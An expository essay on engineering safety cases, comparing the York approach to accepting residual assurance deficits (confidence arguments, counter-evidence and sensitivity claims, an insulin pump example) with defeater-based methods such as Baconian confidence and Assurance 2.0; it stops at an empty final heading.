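# Accepting Residual Assurance Deficits in Safety Cases: The Arguments from Counter-Evidence and Sensitivity

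## Safety cases and the gaps that remain in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British authorities require one before they approve new defence, nuclear and rail systems. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace its theory to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a safety consultancy, took up the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic and made explicit argument the core of the safety case.

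No safety case contains all the evidence its reviewer might want. Engineers can almost always run another test or commission another analysis, but each costs money. The reviewer, who may work for a regulator or the customer, therefore has to decide when a system may go into service with some evidence missing. Reviewers have had little help with that decision. Spriggs (2019), in *Sufficient Assurance?*, remarked that the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British forum for safety engineers, had heard many talks on how to present assurance but none on how to receive it. Standards do not settle the matter either. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case but does not define those words, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues noted in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011).

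### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that a valve closes when the pressure passes a limit. Evidence is any product of the engineering work, such as a test report or design analysis, that an author cites to support a claim. Context is the information a reader needs to understand the claim, including which version of the valve it refers to, where the valve is installed, and how much risk counts as acceptable.

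Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintain. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how lower claims support a higher one. A circle, called a solution, holds a reference to an item of evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run sideways to context and assumptions.

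Hawkins and colleagues draw a small example in which the top rectangle reads "System is acceptably safe to operate". The strategy below it is "Argument over all hazards", with a hazard list beside it as context and an oval for the assumption that the list is complete and correct. Below the strategy, each of two hazards has a rectangle containing the claim that the design mitigates it. An arrow connects the Hazard 1 claim directly to a circle containing the evidence. The Hazard 2 claim rests on a further strategy and two narrower claims, each about a different kind of evidence.

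The diagram records what its author asserts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true. A reader can easily see from the diagram that the whole argument depends on the hazard list, but not whether the list is any good.

### Why some doubt always remains

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If a controller has exactly two modes and is safe in each, it is safe in all its modes. Safety arguments contain some deductive steps, but according to Hawkins and colleagues inductive steps typically dominate. In an inductive step, the writer claims only that if the premises are probably true, the conclusion is probably true too. The step from "both hazards are under control" to "the system is acceptably safe" is inductive because someone may have left a hazard off the list, or two hazards may occur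 together and overwhelm protections that work well against either alone. The step from test results to a claim about behaviour is also inductive, because engineers test a sample of situations but make a claim about all the situations the system will meet.

The step from evidence to claim is especially large for software. Safety engineers usually specify the integrity of a whole system as a failure rate, but statistical testing and operating experience can demonstrate only a limited amount about its software. Many software standards therefore rely on the quality of the development process, and Habli, Hawkins and Kelly contend that this leaves a large inductive gap. A careful process makes correct code more likely but does not show that a particular piece of code is correct.

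Assurance is justified confidence in a claim. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in some part of a safety argument, and it becomes a residual assurance deficit if it is still there when the developer puts the system forward for acceptance. Even a test report with a pass on every line can leave such gaps. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which one may fail to support the claim for which an author cites it:

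- the test cases do not fully capture the safety requirement;
- coverage is poor, so that some of the code never ran during the tests;
- the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether an output is correct, is itself faulty and lets wrong outputs pass;
- the testers departed from the procedure;
- the testers worked, without noticing, on a different version of the software from the one in the system;
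- something corrupted the results between collection and analysis.

A reader cannot detect most of these gaps from the report. Perhaps the most awkward is when the report covers the wrong version of the program, since its results may all be accurate but apply to different software.

Hawkins and colleagues mention an assurance deficit in control software that must always return a value. Suppose the value is the position to which a motor should move a valve. The software has passed its functional tests, but nobody has carried out control flow analysis, in which an engineer or a tool traces the orders in which the program's instructions can execute, without running the program. This analysis could reveal an infinite loop, a block of instructions that repeats forever because the condition for stopping is never met. Software caught in such a loop returns no value, so the valve stays where the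 last command left it. Functional tests can easily miss the fault if only an unusual combination of inputs leads into the loop.

### Two arguments instead of one

When Hawkins and colleagues published their 2011 paper, safety case writers commonly put everything into a single argument. By the paper's account, they usually included anything that could possibly bear on safety, which ruled out very little. The arguments became long and rambling, with some material added "just in case", and a reviewer could overlook a weak step or fail to notice that one was missing. Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing two linked arguments instead.

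The safety argument covers only the system's hazards and what controls them. Each of its claims must be about the system, its parts or their properties, and must have a place in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the steps, context and evidence of the safety argument. Many of its claims are about the products of engineering work, such as test plans, development tools and configuration records. For example, the claim that the control software always returns a value belongs in the safety argument, while the claim that the testers used the released version belongs in the confidence argument. Using the right version doesn't stop the software from hanging, but it gives readers more reason to trust the test results.

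An assurance claim point links the safety argument to a confidence argument. The safety case author marks the point with a small black rectangle on a connecting line in the safety argument, then writes a confidence argument for it. What the confidence argument must establish depends on the line.

Each line between a claim and the strategy or claims beneath it represents an inference that the author asserts. In the hazard example, the author asserts that dealing with every listed hazard is enough to make the system acceptably safe. The confidence argument has to justify that inference even if engineers have dealt with each hazard perfectly.

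A line to context represents a different assertion. An author who cites a list of failure modes for a piece of equipment also asserts, usually without writing it down, that the list suits the present application. A list compiled for a motor in a heated factory may omit failures caused by frost when the same motor is used on a hillside. The list must also be trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, so a reviewer would ask how it was compiled.

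Where the line leads to evidence, the author asserts that this evidence is sufficient for this claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an author who cites stress test results to show that a component can tolerate its operating forces. A reader needs some reason to think that this type of stress testing can show such a thing, and that the testers followed the procedure. Neither question makes sense for a test report in isolation. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, hold that one can judge whether evidence is sufficient only by its capability to address a specific claim. The missing loop analysis is a deficit in this kind of link between evidence and claim. The author has cited functional tests for the claim that the software always returns a value, but functional tests alone are weak evidence that it always does.

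Assurance claim points became part of the standard notation only ten years later, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). In Version 3, an author can also put one point on an item of evidence, to address whether the evidence is sound, and another on the line leading to it, to address whether it is the right evidence to cite.

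At each point, the author must use the confidence argument to give grounds for believing the assertion, show that they have identified the deficits, and explain why those that remain are no cause for concern. That explanation is the argument for accepting a gap. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a confidence argument for every assertion may be impractical for a large system. In that case, they would start with the assertions that bear on the most significant risk reductions.

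How much the separation helps in practice is uncertain. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer and smaller safety arguments, but they describe their experience as preliminary. In *Safety Cases*, which Hawkins co-wrote, Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases in general to be poor. They also consider confirmation bias a credible objection, since people whose task is to argue that a system is safe may notice mainly what supports that conclusion. A written list of deficits offers some protection because the author has to record what is unknown and the reviewer can then question it, but it doesn't protect against a deficit that everyone overlooked.

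### A missing result and a bad result

An assurance deficit differs from a known fault, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that an engineer now carries out the control flow analysis. If every loop in the software ends, the deficit closes and the claim is stronger than before. If one loop can run forever, the developers have counter-evidence, which is evidence against a claim in the safety argument. The claim that the software always returns a value is then false as it stands, and they must repair the code or rebuild the argument around the fault. The rarity of such loops in code of this kind was relevant before the analysis, but it cannot justify accepting a loop that the developers know is there.

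Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as "blind spots" because nobody knows whether the missing evidence would support or undermine the safety case. Engineers can also use a list of deficits to decide where to start looking for counter-evidence, which helps because that search has no natural end.

The risk of the system is also distinct from confidence in the argument. Hawkins and colleagues define risk as expected loss and confidence as the probability that a claim is true. If the control software happens to contain no infinite loop, the missing analysis for such loops doesn't make an accident more likely, but it does leave the reviewer with less reason to believe the safety claim. If an engineer then performs the analysis and finds nothing, confidence rises but the software is no safer than before. A dangerous system can also have a persuasive safety case. A reviewer who lets the system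 into service must still act on what is known, and for that decision a gap in the argument about a severe hazard matters more than the same gap for a minor one.

### Responses other than acceptance

Instead of accepting a deficit, developers can change the design or restrict how the system operates. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a hardware backup when it is impractical to show with enough confidence that software has the properties it needs. For the valve controller, this could be an independent timer that moves the valve to a safe position whenever no value arrives in time. Developers could also allow the controller to run only where a person is ready to work the valve by hand. Measures like these lower the risk even if nobody finds out whether the loop exists.

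Developers can also leave the system as it is and improve the case for it. They might add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as the missing control flow analysis. Or they might gather more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by extending the functional tests to code that earlier tests never reached. More tests of the same kind make the existing evidence more believable, but they share its weakness, because testers may again miss an input that nobody thought of the first time.

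All these remedies cost money, and most introduce new deficits. The timer may fail, or it may trip while the software is healthy, so the safety argument now needs claims about the timer. The analysis tool may contain errors or be unable to determine whether a complicated loop ends. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that nobody can normally remove every deficit and that developers could go on generating evidence forever. They want the cost of addressing a deficit to reflect its risk, so at some point the work stops and somebody has to defend the remaining gaps. A stricter school of safety engineers would first want every defeater (a specific reason for doubt) either answered or shown to carry negligible risk. Hawkins and colleagues defend a remaining gap by arguing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument would be only slightly weaker if the doubt proved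 true.

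## The York view: a gap is acceptable if counter-evidence is unlikely or would matter little

The two arguments grew out of work by University of York researchers for the UK Ministry of Defence. Earlier defence standards had prescribed how contractors should make software safe. Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4, published in 2007, instead required an argument backed by evidence and let contractors choose the method. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues report in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS* that many projects then lacked clear guidance on how to judge their software. The Chinook Mark 3 helicopter team, for example, struggled to determine whether its engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at York for a Standard of Best Practice (SoBP), and the researchers completed an interim version in August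 2009.

Menon and colleagues consider assurance deficits in software almost inevitable, so they ask whether each one is justified. They count a deficit as justified if the cost of addressing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Engineers can apply this test only to deficits they have noticed, so the York method begins with a way of finding them.

### Finding deficits while writing the argument

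In 2009 Hawkins and Kelly proposed looking for deficits with a technique borrowed from HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers use to review plant designs. The engineers take one part of the design at a time, such as the flow through a pipe, and combine it with a short list of guidewords to get possible deviations: no flow, less flow, more flow, reverse flow. For each deviation they ask what could cause it and what would happen next. Hawkins and Kelly applied guidewords to the steps of building a safety argument.

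This is because an argument loses information as its author builds it. Menon and colleagues explain that the author repeatedly decides how to word a claim, which strategy to adopt, what context and assumptions to rely on, and which evidence to provide. Each decision determines what the safety case covers and what it leaves out. In the valve controller, an author who writes "the software always returns a value" hasn't said how soon it returns one. The decision to rely on functional tests leaves out every combination of inputs that the testers didn't try. An author who paused at that step and applied the guideword "less" would ask what follows if the tests cover less than the claim does, and could notice that control flow analysis is missing.

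Hawkins and Kelly have published a worked table for one kind of evidence, the results of functional tests on a system. They treat testing as a process with several inputs and apply guidewords to each. "Less" applied to the people gives testers who are not competent enough, and "as well as" gives developers who also test their own work. "Less" applied to the tools gives a tool that may report a pass although the function is missing. "Other than" applied to the test cases gives a wrongly defined expected output, so the software passes the test but does the wrong thing. The table matches each deviation with a claim for the safety case author to support, for example that the development and testing teams are independent.

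These deviations all concern whether a reader can trust the results. Hawkins and Kelly also want the author to ask whether this type of evidence could support the claim, and whether this particular item can. If not, the author has to find other evidence or change the argument. If it is unclear, a backing argument may be enough, such as an explanation of why laboratory data represents the real system well. For the valve controller, the problem is the type of evidence. Analysis covers more than testing, but Hawkins and Kelly note that its results depend on the accuracy of the model and of the assumptions about the hardware.

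### Judging how much a deficit matters

Menon and colleagues judge the impact of a deficit in two stages. They first ask how much the whole safety argument depends on the truth of the claim that the deficit affects. Some parts of a system do more than others to reduce risk. Their example is a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several redundant channels and passes on the majority result. A claim about the voter needs more confidence than a claim about a component that does less to reduce risk. If the project has already set safety integrity requirements, developers can use them to rank the claims.

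They then ask how much the missing information could add to confidence in that claim. For the claim that the valve software always returns a value, a control flow analysis could add a great deal, but another run of the same functional tests would add almost nothing. The impact of the deficit depends on both judgements, so a large gap in the support for a minor claim can matter less than a small gap in the support for a claim that accounts for most of the risk reduction.

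The developers then place the deficit in one of three bands:

- An intolerable deficit could affect the claimed level of risk so much that no circumstances justify leaving it.
- A tolerable deficit has an impact that is more than negligible but not necessarily intolerable. Developers may leave it only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the impact of leaving it.
- A broadly acceptable deficit has a negligible impact, and developers need spend nothing more on it.

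The bands come from the British approach to risk, which *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) describes as a legal requirement that risks from safety-related systems be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under ALARP, money buys protection, such as the timer on the valve controller, whereas under the York scheme it buys information, such as the control flow analysis. Menon and colleagues tentatively suggest that their framework helps to establish a risk position that is as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP).

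In principle, developers could do a formal cost-benefit analysis for each tolerable deficit. They would compare the cost of obtaining the missing information with the possible cost of going without it, such as adding protection elsewhere in the system. Menon and colleagues expect a qualitative comparison to be more useful in many cases. Either way, they want developers to write down why the deficit is acceptable.

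The band a deficit falls into depends on the system. The same valve software might control an ornamental fountain or the coolant supply of a reactor, and the missing loop analysis could be broadly acceptable in the fountain and intolerable in the reactor. Menon and colleagues conclude that nobody can declare a standard form of argument sufficient in advance, so the author has to adapt it to each system.

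Managers decide whether to go ahead, with advice from people such as an independent safety adviser, and the project must record who took part. If a deficit remains unjustified, the managers may add safety work to the plan or have the developers repeat earlier steps. When the project can't afford more work on the software, development may continue only if somebody identifies measures elsewhere in the system that justify the deficit. This requires cooperation from other developers and approval across the whole system. If nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit, the next step is to consider a different use or environment for the software.

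### The confidence argument, claim by claim

Two years later, Hawkins and colleagues turned the judgement about deficits into a pattern, which is a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of a particular system. An author fills in one copy for each assurance claim point. The claim at the top is that sufficient confidence exists in whatever the author asserts at that point. Six kinds of claim support it:

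- **CC1:** credible support exists for the truth of the assertion.
- **CC2:** the author has identified the assurance deficits at this point.
- **CC3:** the residual deficits are acceptable.
- **CC4:** this particular deficit is acceptable.
- **CC5:** significant counter-evidence associated with the deficit is sufficiently unlikely to exist.
- **CC6:** the sensitivity of the safety argument to the deficit is acceptably low.

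CC1, CC2 and CC3 are all directly beneath the top claim. CC1 is the positive case, which the author breaks down until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited material counts in favour of the claim. A strong CC1 isn't enough, because a reader can accept that the evidence is good and still wonder what is missing from it.

CC2 therefore has to show that the author looked for what is missing. Hawkins and colleagues ask for the identification of deficits to be as complete as practicable. CC3 depends heavily on this because it addresses the identified deficits one by one, so an unrecorded deficit is never discussed. For each identified deficit, the author adds a copy of CC4 and supports it with CC5, CC6 or both, as the diagram's "at least 1-of-2" marking permits.

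CC5 and CC6 correspond to the two quantities engineers usually use to assess a hazard, the likelihood of an accident and the severity of the harm. Hawkins and colleagues speak of the risk associated with a deficit, and would have experts judge how likely it is that some chain of events makes the assertion false (CC5) and how much that would damage the main safety argument (CC6). Because the damage in CC6 is to the argument, it can be slight even where the hazard is severe. If two independent lines of evidence both support the claim that a dangerous valve will close, losing one may leave the claim well supported.

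For items of evidence, Hawkins and colleagues use a second version of the pattern, which splits the confidence argument into whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim. Each part has its own positive case, list of deficits and reasons for accepting them. They consider trustworthiness generally easier to argue than appropriateness, and they separate the two so that both receive attention. In the valve controller, even if competent testers followed the procedure perfectly on the right version of the software, the missing control flow analysis would still be a deficit in appropriateness.

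Suppose the valve software contains only four loops, and each appears to count up to a fixed limit. The author could cite this under CC5 as a reason to think an infinite loop is unlikely. Suppose also that the developers have added an independent timer as a backup. The author could then argue under CC6 that the system would remain acceptably safe even if the software did hang. A reviewer may doubt either argument without doubting the other, because the timer works the same way however many loops there are.

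Hawkins and colleagues deliberately keep their argument qualitative and don't attach numbers to "sufficiently unlikely" or "acceptably low". They think anyone who wants to quantify confidence must first reason about where the uncertainty comes from, unless the evidence is purely statistical. They leave the figures to people who find them useful.

None of the six claims covers cost, which determines under ACARP whether a tolerable deficit may remain. Hawkins and colleagues write that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk. But a safety case author who has shown under CC5 or CC6 that the risk is low has put the deficit near the broadly acceptable band. The pattern has no obvious place for a deficit that matters somewhat but is left open because closing it would cost too much.

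### Where to look for counter-evidence

Defence Standard 00-56 requires people to challenge and try to refute a safety case throughout the system's life. They can use a list of deficits to see where to start.

For the missing control flow analysis, Hawkins and colleagues would have the safety case's author ask how likely the analysis would be to detect an infinite loop. This question is narrower than whether the software is safe. If the author cannot honestly call a loop improbable, the obvious response is to run the analysis.

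If the author does call it improbable, the reason for that estimate has to come from somewhere other than the missing analysis, perhaps from the structure of the code or from experience with similar programs. Menon and colleagues note that other projects may already have found counter-evidence related to the same kind of deficit, and that its effect on safety there gives an indication of what the deficit could mean here. If an earlier valve controller turned out to contain an infinite loop and its developers had to redesign the shutdown system, the new safety case's author has learned that such loops occur and can seriously damage the argument. This experience is relevant to both CC5 and CC6.

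Under the Standard of Best Practice, before managers accept a safety argument, they should see evidence of a search for counter-evidence, along with an assessment of how any relevant finding affects the argument. The 2011 pattern has no separate claim that this search and assessment were done. An author who follows only the pattern could support CC5 with general reasons why counter-evidence is unlikely and never mention a search.

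### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their pattern with a hypothetical wearable insulin pump for people with diabetes. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument covers five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the materials.

The argument has four items of context: the design documentation, the list of credible hazards, the details of patients and the environments in which they use the pump, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Each has its own assurance claim point. If someone uses the pump in a hospital in an unplanned way, for example, the definition of routine use may no longer fit and the safety argument may no longer hold.

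The authors' most detailed confidence argument is for the design documentation. The safety argument relies on these documents to describe the pump, so it may fail if the real pump differs from them. As with evidence, the authors consider separately whether the documents are trustworthy and whether they are appropriate.

Under trustworthiness they consider the word processor. The engineers wrote the design document with a commercial program, and a fault in that program could have corrupted the text, perhaps by changing a figure or dropping a line. Nobody has shown that this didn't happen. The authors accept the deficit with two claims:

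- **Counter-evidence:** there are no field reports of deficiencies in the word processing tool.
- **Sensitivity:** testing and analysis of the pump, elsewhere in the argument, limit how much depends on this deficit.

The sensitivity claim works because engineers also get information about the design from testing and analysing the pump as built. The York authors expect that observations of the real pump would reveal a wrong design value in the document. They list a second deficit in trustworthiness, that the safety case might refer to the wrong version of the document, but they do not work out its two claims.

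Under appropriateness they consider alterations by the patient. Here the document may be free of errors and may have described the pump correctly when it left the factory. A patient who later modifies the pump makes the description out of date, and the safety argument then concerns a device that this patient no longer has. Again there are two claims:

- **Counter-evidence:** people generally consider this group of patients responsible, and there are no reports of tampering.
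- **Sensitivity:** consistency and reasonableness checks within the pump would reveal tampering with high probability.

If the checks found a problem, they would raise an alarm, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the rest of the safety argument is not especially sensitive to the possibility of tampering. This protection differs in kind from the one in the word processor example, where other evidence about the pump makes up for a possible fault in the document before any patient receives the device. With tampering, a feature of the pump itself has to respond while the patient is wearing it.

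The next level of the safety argument is about excess insulin, which can drive blood sugar too low. The authors divide the problem by whether the pump is delivering a steady background supply, delivering a larger dose to cover a meal or correct a high reading, or being primed before use. For the larger doses, they distinguish infusions that the patient commanded from those the patient did not. They suggest that the argument's author might defend this inference as a tautology, since every infusion is one or the other and no third kind could be discovered.

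The definitions behind that division are less certain. Some insulin pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and an attacker might use the connection to trigger an infusion. If the definition of a commanded infusion doesn't make clear whether it includes such a dose, two engineers could each assume that the other's part of the argument covers it. The division into two classes is still logically complete, but there is a gap in the context. This is why Hawkins and colleagues give inferences and context separate claim points.

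The pump example shows what the claims look like when written out. It does not test whether they would persuade a regulator, or whether deficits accepted this way later prove harmless. The paper reports only preliminary experience beyond this example.

### Later guidance from York

How low must the likelihood or the sensitivity be? Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, came closer to an answer. They wrote for large defence projects in which many suppliers contribute software to one platform, such as a ship or an aircraft. They kept the split between a risk argument and a confidence argument, and they tied the uncertainty that may remain to the criticality of the software. For the principle that software must satisfy its safety requirements, they set these levels:

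| Criticality | What the supplier must do | Uncertainty that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Provide absolute assurance | None |
| High | Take all reasonably practicable steps | Some, if it is unlikely to lead to a violation of the requirement |
| Medium | Take steps to demonstrate satisfaction | Could lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined operating circumstances |
| Low | Take steps to demonstrate satisfaction | Could lead to a violation, though not one to expect in normal operation |

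The possibility of an infinite loop that only a rare combination of inputs can trigger might therefore be acceptable in software of low criticality. At the high level, the supplier would first have to take every reasonably practicable step to rule out such a loop, probably including control flow analysis if the program is small. At the critical level, the supplier would have to rule it out.

The demand for absolute assurance is hard to reconcile with the rest of the York work, since Menon and colleagues had written that nobody can normally demonstrate the claims of a software safety argument with absolute certainty. The way Hawkins and Kelly assign criticality may ease the conflict, because they consider how severe the hazardous outcome is, how much control the software has, and what redundancy other equipment on the platform provides. A supplier with a gap in critical software that no analysis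 can close might ask the platform's designers for a hardware backup. The software could then move to a lower criticality level, where some uncertainty is permissible. In that case, the choice of level already accounts for part of what an author would argue under CC6.

A supplier who knows only its own product can't make a sensitivity argument, because it can describe how the software might fail but not what the failure would do to the platform. Hawkins and Kelly therefore want the project to tell each supplier early on how its software could contribute to the platform's hazards and how critical each contribution is. For example, the supplier of valve software can't argue that a hang would matter little until it knows whether the valve feeds a fountain or a reactor.

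York's patterns for software safety arguments also allow gaps that the author creates deliberately. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly make some claims optional, including the claim that each level of the design correctly carries over the safety requirements from the level above. An author may replace that claim with a bare assumption, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that this significantly reduces assurance and may have to be justified with a further argument. For that argument they refer to an "argument justification" pattern, which was one of the five patterns in the Ministry of Defence's Standard of Best Practice but is not among the five that the catalogue lists.

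Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried the patterns in two real-world case studies and made the ability to reveal assurance deficits one of their criteria. This criterion measures how well authors find deficits, which belongs under CC2, not whether they then accept the right ones.

*3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits*, more recent guidance from the University of York, focuses less on the argument and more on the system. It warns that deficits may lead to systematic failures and sets the objective that they should not present an unacceptable risk. The four strategies are to change the design or its requirements, restrict operation, generate the missing information, or accept the risk. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues had listed four ways to mitigate a deficit and treated acceptance as a separate judgement about what remained. The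 new guidance mentions neither the likelihood of counter-evidence nor sensitivity as a ground for acceptance. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the 2011 pattern, including for machine learning.

The same guidance also allows operators to start with tight restrictions and relax them as experience with the system reduces the uncertainty. The valve controller might at first run only with a person standing by to move the valve by hand, which would keep the risk tolerable while the deficit was at its largest. If the controller then ran for long enough under varied conditions without hanging, the deficit would have shrunk and the operator could withdraw that person.

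## The stricter view: every doubt must be answered or shown to carry negligible risk

The York pattern lets an author leave a deficit open after arguing that counter-evidence is unlikely or would do little damage. Two other groups of researchers treat an open doubt as unfinished work. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) that confidence in a claim grows only as engineers eliminate specific reasons to doubt it. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International developed a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they explain that a safety case under this method is complete only when its authors are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to use the system.

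### Eliminating doubts one at a time

Goodenough and colleagues start from the fact that safety arguments are defeasible, meaning that a reader can have good reason to accept one and still have to give it up after learning more. They write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the remaining letters are defeaters. The list of defeaters ends in dots because nobody ever has a complete one.

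A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence, or the rule that connects them. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with an argument, adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he is not British, wherever he was born.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. If Harry was really born in London, he may well be British, but the argument from Bermuda no longer supports it.
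- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the rule. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not by itself make him British. He could still have acquired citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom.

In the valve controller, the missing control flow analysis leaves an undercutting defeater open, since accurate test results do not rule out an infinite loop. A test report for the wrong version would be an undermining defeater, and a loop shown to run forever would be a rebutting one. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) equates defeaters with what users of Goal Structuring Notation call assurance deficits. The terms match well for unresolved doubts, but a confirmed rebutting defeater would be counter-evidence in York's terminology.

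The idea of gaining confidence by elimination goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later measured this confidence by counting the reasons eliminated. If engineers have identified *n* defeaters of a claim and eliminated *i* of them, the claim's "Baconian probability" is *i*/*n*.

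Goodenough and colleagues consider a program with four blocks of code and try to show that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the block runs. One successful test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4. There are four rebutting defeaters, one for the possibility that each block contains such an error, and the test eliminates three of them. The argument relies on the rule that a block which has run successfully contains no egregious error. This is true by definition, so a short proof eliminates the one undercutting defeater. Three undermining defeaters remain: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. In total, four of the eight defeaters are eliminated (4/8).

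A count of 4/8 should not be simplified to 1/2, because the 8 is the number of doubts the engineers identified. A count of 0/8 would mean that nobody had eliminated a doubt yet, not that the claim is false.

Counts from different parts of an argument combine by pooling the defeaters. Suppose engineers have eliminated *i* of *m* defeaters for one lower claim, *j* of *n* for another, and *k* of *p* for the step that joins them. If no defeater appears twice, the count for the upper claim is (*i* + *j* + *k*)/(*m* + *n* + *p*). A defeater that affects both lower claims is counted only once.

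### What the Baconian count leaves out

The count is almost unrelated to the probability that the claim is true. Goodenough and colleagues suppose that each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the probability that all four blocks are free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. The test leaves only block 3 in doubt, which raises the probability to 0.999 and the count for these four defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues consider the difference a strength of the count, because it shows clearly what the test achieved, while the probability hardly changes. But a reviewer deciding whether block 3 may stay untested needs the one in a thousand figure, which the count leaves out. Where likelihood matters, they would write it into the claim, for example "The system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then count the reasons to doubt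 that claim.

Counts for different arguments are not comparable, so a regulator could not set a pass mark. The same program has two paths from start to finish, and an author could just as well argue path by path. The single test would then eliminate one of two rebutting defeaters, giving a count of 1/2 instead of 3/4, although the program, the test and the untested block are the same.

Every defeater also has the same weight. In the valve controller, an open doubt about infinite loops would count the same as one about a missing signature on a test record. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that the count should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but they left this for later work. Once a defeater has been eliminated, more evidence of the same kind has no effect. For example, if 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a defeater, another 15,000 don't change the count.

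Rushby adds that authors can easily inflate the count by listing many similar doubts that are easy to answer. He also has reservations about the group's later method, eliminative argumentation, in which the author tries to refute the claim that the system is unsafe instead of supporting the claim that it is safe. Engineers have used it, apparently with success, on real systems, including the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Rushby wants authors to search for defeaters, but he doubts that defeaters should be the main content of the case. The most telling defeaters concern how the system achieves safety, and critics can hardly formulate these without a detailed positive argument. A positive argument also has to be coherent, whereas nothing indicates when a list of defeaters is complete.

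Goodenough and colleagues see only two ways to handle a system that sometimes fails in the cold, which are to repair it or to narrow the claim to use above freezing. Both suit a doubt that has turned out to be justified, but the framework offers less for a doubt that nobody can settle. They observe that York's claim about acceptable residual deficits would translate into an argument that confidence is sufficient despite some uneliminated defeaters, but the top claim in their own confidence argument is that all the defeaters have been eliminated. An author who can eliminate only seven of eight defeaters has not supported that claim and has no rule for deciding whether 7/8 is enough.

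### Indefeasible justification

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires the justification for using a system to be indefeasible before work on the case can stop. This means that the case's authors have considered and countered doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, provided that the authors have examined them and consciously decided that they do not matter enough. A case fails the test if its authors may have overlooked doubts, or if they have noticed a doubt and made no decision about it.

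Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step from lower claims to an upper claim to be deductive. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the upper one, the step is fallacious or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The safety case's author closes the gap by adding a side-claim. In an argument over hazards, the side-claim is that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. The conclusion is still not certain, since it depends on evidence and on human judgement of each step, but the author has written down everything it depends on.

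A doubt can begin as just a suspicion. Suppose a reviewer of the valve controller is uneasy about the functional tests. In Clarissa, the software that the Assurance 2.0 team built to support the method, the reviewer adds a red oval that points to the suspect part of the diagram. Someone then has to turn the suspicion into a defeater specific enough to investigate, such as "an untested combination of inputs leads into an infinite loop". Until someone resolves the doubt, Clarissa treats the affected claim and every claim above it that depends on it as unsupported, whether or not the reviewer has shown that the doubt is right.

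If control flow analysis shows that every loop ends, the author has refuted the defeater and the claim is supported again. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the defeater and its answer on file, since later reviewers may have the same worry. If the analysis finds a loop that can run forever, the developers must change the software, the argument or both. If the flaw is insignificant, they may instead explicitly accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

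A doubt about testing can be answered without more tests, by giving a reason why the feared failure cannot happen or would already have appeared. Rushby imagines a critic who objects that a program may fail only in runs much longer than the tested ones. The reply could be formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible run, or static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it and can rule out certain kinds of error in all runs. It might also be enough to show that the program repeats the same cycle and carries nothing over from one cycle to the next, so that a longer run would reveal nothing new.

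### Accepting a residual doubt

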